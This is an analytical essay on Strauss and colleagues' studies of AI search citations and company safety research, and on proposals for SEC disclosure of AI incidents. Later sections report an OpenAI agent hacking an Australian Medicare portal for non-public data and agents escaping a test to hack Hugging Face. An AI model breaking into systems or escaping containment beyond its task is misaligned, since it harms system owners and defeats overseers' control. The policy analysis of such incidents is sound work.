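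The most useful result comes from comparing two systems on the same question. The authors estimated how many extra citations each system gave for each extra page it read. The figure ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, so ten more pages brought about two to five more citations. It varied much more among each company's products than between companies. Perplexity's reasoning versions scored about 0.44, more than twice the figure for some of its other versions. The companies evidently could credit more of the pages their systems read, because some of their products already did.

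Angelopoulos and colleagues found, however, that users preferred answers with more citations even when the cited pages did not support the claims. A company competing for users' approval could therefore add links that do not support its answers. The attribution study did not test whether the citations were accurate, but Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports a test that did. The testers gave eight chatbots excerpts from news articles, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. All eight did badly, even though the testers had chosen excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace within its first three results.

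Strauss and his coauthors propose a common format for search logs. Each page would carry a fixed identifier and a score for its relevance to the question that stay attached until the final answer. An outsider could then list every page the system had retrieved and check whether the answer credited the most relevant ones. However, a company could still delete entries before anyone saw the logs.

The study has since appeared in *Data & Policy*, which also published the theory of attention rents, as *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The journal version puts more weight on selective logging, which it treats as a policy problem in its own right. Its data still come from the spring of 2025, so the figures describe older products. The finding of most lasting interest is that the gap was 76% larger for shopping and other commercial questions than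 for other questions. When an answer to a commercial question omits a link, a review site can lose a sales commission as well as a reader.

### Research on AI in everyday use

The third study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), examined which risks AI companies investigate in public. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They wanted to know how much of this work dealt with AI products in use rather than models in a laboratory.

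They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", which removed about half the papers. A language model then screened the rest for whether they concerned safety or reliability, which left 1,178. It also assigned each of these to one of eight categories, including alignment (making a model behave as people intend), testing and evaluation, and risks after release. Their paper names three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different places, which would make the sorting hard to repeat. For most of their counts, they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

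They found that the companies' safety work was concentrated on alignment and testing, most of it before release. They also write that companies "severely neglect" the risks of products in use, citing a figure of 4%. That figure comes from a separate keyword search for eight areas of risk, which matched 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI of every kind, not just those on safety. Only about 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, and much of the rest was on topics unrelated to hospitals or fraud.

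The same search matched 217 of 3,578 university papers, or 6%. If commercial pressure were the main reason for the neglect, that share should be far higher. Dividing the authors' counts by each group's total output shows where they differ.

| Area of risk | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
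| Accuracy | 8 | 16 |
| Effects on behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published relatively little on medicine and misinformation, but twice as much as universities on accuracy, which includes models inventing facts. This fits a milder version of the authors' argument, in which companies study the failures that annoy paying customers and leave research on harm to other people to outsiders. Companies and universities did equally little research on persuasion, flattery and addiction, which the authors particularly worry about.

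The small numbers partly reflect the search terms. For medicine, the paper lists "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the count could miss a study of how chatbots advise patients. Some gaps are too wide for the search terms to explain. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families were already suing Character.AI, an AI companion company, over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies use every day to keep harmful material out of their products.

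What companies publish may not reflect what they care about. The authors left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's risks and the tests they ran on it. They also counted papers, not staff or money. A company can watch its products closely without writing a paper about it, and the authors complain that companies collect detailed records of how people use their systems and keep them private. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it wanted to keep its findings from competitors. If so, a shortage of papers would reflect limited disclosure rather than limited research.

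In a report on misuse in early 2025, Anthropic described people using Claude to commit recruitment fraud, develop malware and run networks of fake social media accounts for political influence. It had also built Clio, a tool for studying users' conversations while protecting their privacy. This research on real-world use counts against the charge of neglect. Strauss and colleagues reply that such reports concentrate on malicious users and omit harm from a company's own pursuit of profit, and that Clio covers people who use Anthropic's app but not the businesses that build Claude into their own products. Their reply is fair, but it supports only the narrower complaint that the company chooses which of its products' harms the public hears about.

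The authors offer two explanations for the pattern: commercial pressure, and a belief among AI researchers that the gravest danger is that the model itself might one day act against human interests. A company that avoids a subject because the findings could hurt sales will probably go on avoiding it until someone compels it to report, whereas a researcher who thinks another risk is more serious might change course if given good data on products in use. Counting papers cannot distinguish between these explanations, and *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, still gives both. It appeared in the engineering journal *IEEE Access* and uses the same papers, so it does not cover anything that companies published after March 2025.

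## The case for mandatory disclosure and its critics

The project's three studies had to estimate from outside what AI companies could have looked up in their own records. Strauss and his coauthors want the law to require companies to publish more of those records. They first proposed this for companies such as Google and Amazon in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared.

### What technology companies' accounts leave out

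Companies listed on US stock exchanges file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. In *Regulating Big Tech*, Mazzucato, Strauss and colleagues (2023) complain that the 10-Ks of the five largest technology companies disclose little about their free services, their user numbers or how they make money from those users.

Segment reporting rules help explain why. A company must publish separate results for each large segment of its business, but the segments follow how its managers have organised it. A unit counts as a segment only if the company's top decision-maker reviews its results separately. Even then, the company generally has to report those results separately only if the unit accounts for at least 10% of revenue, profit or assets.

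Google Maps shows how much this can hide. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports Maps as part of "Google Services", together with Search, YouTube and Android. Even if Alphabet's managers ran Maps as a separate unit, it could bring in over $30 billion a year and still fall below the revenue threshold, because Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was $350 billion. Much of the value of Maps to Alphabet is also indirect, because it keeps people using Google. Investors cannot tell from the accounts how many people depend on Maps or how much of the map Google has sold to advertisers.

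Mazzucato and Strauss (2022) argued that combined accounts hinder competition authorities. To judge a company's power, an authority has to compare its prices, costs and investment, and these accounts obscure all three. In the Gulf Times version of their article, they wrote that regulators are "effectively starting from scratch with each case".

### Operating metrics

*Algorithmic Attention Rents*, the 2024 paper that set out the theory, proposes as a remedy that companies publish operating metrics every quarter for any product with more than 100 million monthly users. Operating metrics are the non-financial measures a company uses to run its service. A threshold based on users would catch free products that a revenue threshold misses. The paper also proposes that companies explain how they turn users' attention into income.

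| Metric | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | How many people rely on a product, even a free one | The company decides who counts as "active" |
| Share of ads on a page | How much of the visible space the company sells | The share falls if the company stops labelling some paid results as ads |
| Traffic sent to other sites | Whether suppliers and publishers still get visitors | Traffic also falls when users find a good answer without leaving |

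The metrics are most useful together and over time. If a search engine's user numbers stay flat while its share of ads rises from 20% to 30% and it sends fewer people to other sites, the company is probably taking more from the users and suppliers it already has. But none of these figures measures the quality of the results, so a regulator could use them to decide where to look for an attention rent, but would still have to compare individual paid and organic results to find one.

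### The proposal for AI companies

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. President Trump had just proposed that listed companies report every six months instead of every quarter. The authors would accept less frequent reports in return for better ones, although the earlier plan had depended on quarterly figures. They disclosed that O'Reilly has invested in the Long Term Stock Exchange, which had campaigned for the change.

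They propose that the SEC first issue guidance on which AI events and risks are "material". Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both its probability and its size, so a 1% chance of losing $10 billion may matter more than a certain loss of $10 million. The law sets no fixed numerical cut-off. The authors' examples of material AI incidents include a major outage, a model failure that misprices loans, and the sudden loss of an outside model on which a product depends.

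They would then add an AI-incident item to Form 8-K, the notice that listed companies file between regular reports when something important happens. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require an 8-K, while others require one only if the company judges them material. The new item is modeled on a 2023 SEC rule that gives companies four business days to report a cyberattack. According to ComplianceHub, that period starts when the company decides the attack is material, which may be long after it happened.

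The 10-K would gain a permanent section on AI. In it, a company would explain each year where it uses AI, who is responsible for it, how it tests and monitors its systems, and which suppliers of models, data and computing it could not easily replace. Standard digital tags would let analysts compare companies.

The authors also want the SEC to keep prosecuting "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. Finally, they would reverse parts of the 2012 JOBS Act, which made it easier for large companies to stay private and so avoid filing these forms. Before 2012, a company generally had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record. The Act raised that to 2,000, or 500 who are not "accredited", meaning wealthy or high-earning, and excluded employees paid in shares from the count. An investment vehicle counts as one shareholder, so 40 vehicles with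 100 investors each add only 40 to the count. The authors would count the investors in each vehicle. They also suggest going beyond the old law by requiring a company to report once it has, for example, raised $1 billion privately or reached 250 shareholders.

Operating metrics have a smaller role in this plan than in the 2024 one, which would have let outsiders look for exploitation themselves. Under this plan, a sudden change in user numbers, clicks on advertisements or the rate of harmful answers would prompt a company's lawyers to consider whether to file an 8-K. The company would decide when its numbers warranted disclosure, and the public would not necessarily see them.

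To show that current rules fall short, the authors collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies, dated November 2022 to September 2025. A language model classified the tone of the 7,440 with usable text and found 67% positive, 18% negative and 15% neutral. Most of the disclosures appeared under a voluntary catch-all heading, which suggests that companies did not know where else to put them. The authors conclude that companies use the form to announce good news and rarely mention risks. But they do not compare these filings with 8-Ks on other subjects, and companies may have more AI contracts than AI accidents to report. The filings also provide little evidence about the largest companies. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together made less than 1% of them, so the authors think the annual section matters more for these companies.

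### A market or a superintelligence

In the Tech Policy Press article *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) contrast two accounts of where AI's dangers come from. In one, a superintelligent system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI is an ordinary commercial technology, and companies competing for profit and market share release it too early or design it to hook its users, as happened with social media. The SEC proposal rests on the second account. Strauss and O'Reilly write that market competition, "not rogue models", drives the risks that companies now need to disclose.

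Their argument is strongest where a company gains from the harm, as with a chatbot that flatters people to keep them talking. It also has a practical advantage, because courts and investors have decades of experience with company reports and almost none with measuring how dangerous a model is. But the two accounts are compatible, since competition could push a company to build a system it cannot control. In 2026 an OpenAI agent did something that no customer or manager had asked for.

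### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved non-public data from it. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

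OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and testing. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff read the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner. OpenAI has since apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

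The proposed rules would not have bound OpenAI because it was a private company. Even if OpenAI had been listed, the existing cyber item on Form 8-K would not have applied, because it covers attacks on a company's own systems and in this case OpenAI's agent was the attacker.

If OpenAI had been listed and the proposed AI item had been law, it would have had nothing to file in June, when nobody there had noticed the breach. Had it judged the breach material on Wednesday 12 August, it would have had to file by Tuesday 18 August, 23 days before it emailed Services Australia. But it might have judged the breach immaterial, because the breach cost it little at first and apparently exposed no patient data. On the other hand, breaking into a government's computers may be a crime, and the authors' test includes a meaningful effect on "compliance". A cautious lawyer would probably have advised filing,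 though another could have defended waiting for the investigation to finish. The breach became a serious business problem largely because the public found out, so a company that expects to keep an incident quiet has a reason to call it immaterial.

An 8-K is also addressed to investors, so Services Australia would have had to learn of a security flaw in its own website from an American securities filing. Australia is considering a more direct form of disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes an official recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. An OpenAI executive told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes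 new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

The most important part of the SEC plan here is the reversal of the JOBS Act changes. Without it, the other four parts would not cover any AI company that chose to stay private. With it, OpenAI would have had to file reports long before the breach, because it had raised many times the suggested $1 billion limit.

### What Anthropic disclosed before going public

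In October 2026, as it prepared to go public, Anthropic gave investors the kind of prospectus that Strauss and O'Reilly had asked for. A company selling shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, Form S-1, that describes its business, finances and risks. Anthropic's has about 240,000 words, including 69,800 about risk. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Meta's risk section had 15,600. Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

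The filing's length doesn't show how much readers learned from it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read it closely, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) he calls such documents mostly repetitive boilerplate that no one will read. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and what it would give up for safety. He still learned a good deal from the filing, including that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, that it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and that a special class of share lets its founders largely run the company. These are the kinds of facts about dependencies and governance that Strauss and his coauthors want in a 10-K.

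Anthropic disclosed them under general securities law, which weakens the case for a separate AI section. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee reached a similar view in December 2025. Jia explains in *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* that the committee wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it and report its effects on their operations and products, all within the existing headings. The committee agreed with Strauss and his coauthors that companies need guidance. But a prospectus is a special case, because a company writes it when it needs buyers for its shares and faces heavy liability for leaving things out. Anthropic's later 10-Ks will be a better test of whether general rules produce specific information every year. Its disclosures also came late, after it had raised its $141 billion.

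### Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents to the state. In the European Union, the AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, which addresses part of what the project tried to learn from its quiz on paywalled books. The makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents.

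| | Proposed 8-K item | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Listed companies that use AI | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What triggers a report | Material effect on the business | Injury, death or signs of catastrophic risk | Serious harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure |
| Deadline | Four business days after judging it material | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Without undue delay |
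| Who sees the report | Everyone | State officials | EU and national officials |

Both laws apply whether or not a company has sold shares to the public, so they cover private companies that the SEC cannot. But the proposed item would cover a wider range of businesses, including a bank whose model misprices loans, and its reports would be public. Strauss and colleagues say that European duties complement financial reporting but cannot replace it. They add that the SEC could draw on the EU's reporting duties in its own guidance, since companies subject to those duties already collect incident data.

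A disclosure law that covers more than investors' concerns can still set its reporting threshold too high. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Medicare breach, which injured no one, would probably have fallen below it too. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

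### Investors and everyone else

Materiality protects investors, whose interests can conflict with those of users. Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, makes this complaint about Anthropic in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, though he doesn't discuss Strauss. He writes that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but leaves out the harm Anthropic's products could do to other people. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. He suggests a second document, a "Public Risk Statement".

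Strauss and his coauthors expect harm to others to hurt the company too, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers, and so to matter to investors. They cite the case against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. This depends on victims identifying the harm and suing, so it works badly for attention rents, the harm Strauss has studied most. Attention rents raise profits, and their victims rarely notice them. Shareholders might welcome the news that a chatbot was steering people towards worse products at a higher margin. The older plan for operating metrics deals with this better because it was written partly for competition authorities.

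### Will anyone read it, and will it change anything?

The best-known critics of mandatory disclosure, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that it routinely fails because people do not read the documents, do not understand them or cannot use them to make a better choice. They discuss disclosure in general, with examples such as loan terms and medical consent forms, not Strauss's proposals. Their criticism applies most directly to notices for ordinary consumers. Analysts, journalists and lawyers read company reports for a living, and one careful reader can inform thousands of others, as Mowshowitz did with Anthropic's S-1.

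Boilerplate disclosure is a problem even for professionals. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis in which 56% of the 500 largest US companies named AI as a risk in their annual reports, and an academic study that found such passages superficial. They hope guidance with concrete examples would help, but admit it is unclear whether the SEC's last attempt to curb boilerplate, in 2020, worked. The operating metrics are harder to pad than prose, which is another argument for disclosing them. But companies can game metrics too, for example by logging fewer of the pages a search tool reads so that it appears to cite a larger share of them.

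Publishing metrics could also give away trade secrets. A rival could see which products were growing fastest, and an attacker might welcome a high published rate of successful "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. But quarterly totals would reveal much less than the ranking algorithm. *Quality over Quantity* (2025), an earlier version of the SEC proposal, points out that companies already track these figures, so the cost of disclosure should be low. Regulators could receive the most sensitive numbers in confidence, though outsiders could not then check them.

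Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), question whether transparency makes companies answerable. They discuss algorithms in general and do not address Strauss. They argue that revealing a practice changes nothing if nobody has the power to stop it, and that companies can hide important facts among trivial ones. Strauss and his coauthors partly agree, which is why they include enforcement in their proposal. They say in their working paper that disclosure of cyberattacks improved after the SEC brought cases, and that its 2023 rule "seems to have worked". But their citation for the second claim is the rule itself, and they do not compare companies' security before and after it. Even when a disclosure rule of this kind is well enforced, a company can continue a harmful practice as long as it discloses it.

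### Risks that cannot wait for a report

An 8-K describes something that has already happened. That is tolerable for a mispriced loan, which a bank can correct, but a report is little use after a catastrophe. Writing about AI regulation in general, Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that governments that wait until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They want governments to build their ability to act beforehand. Others favour direct limits, such as safety tests that a model must pass before release.

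Strauss and colleagues concede that corporate disclosure cannot fully address opaque systems whose abilities emerge unexpectedly. They still prefer to regulate AI by its effects on a business, and they call limits based on technical measures arbitrary. The objection has some merit, because a computing threshold can exempt a small model that does great damage and cover a large one that does none. But the Medicare agent was still in training and testing at OpenAI when it broke into the portal, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice. Until it noticed, the company had no incident to disclose, and only better containment or closer monitoring could have stopped the agent.
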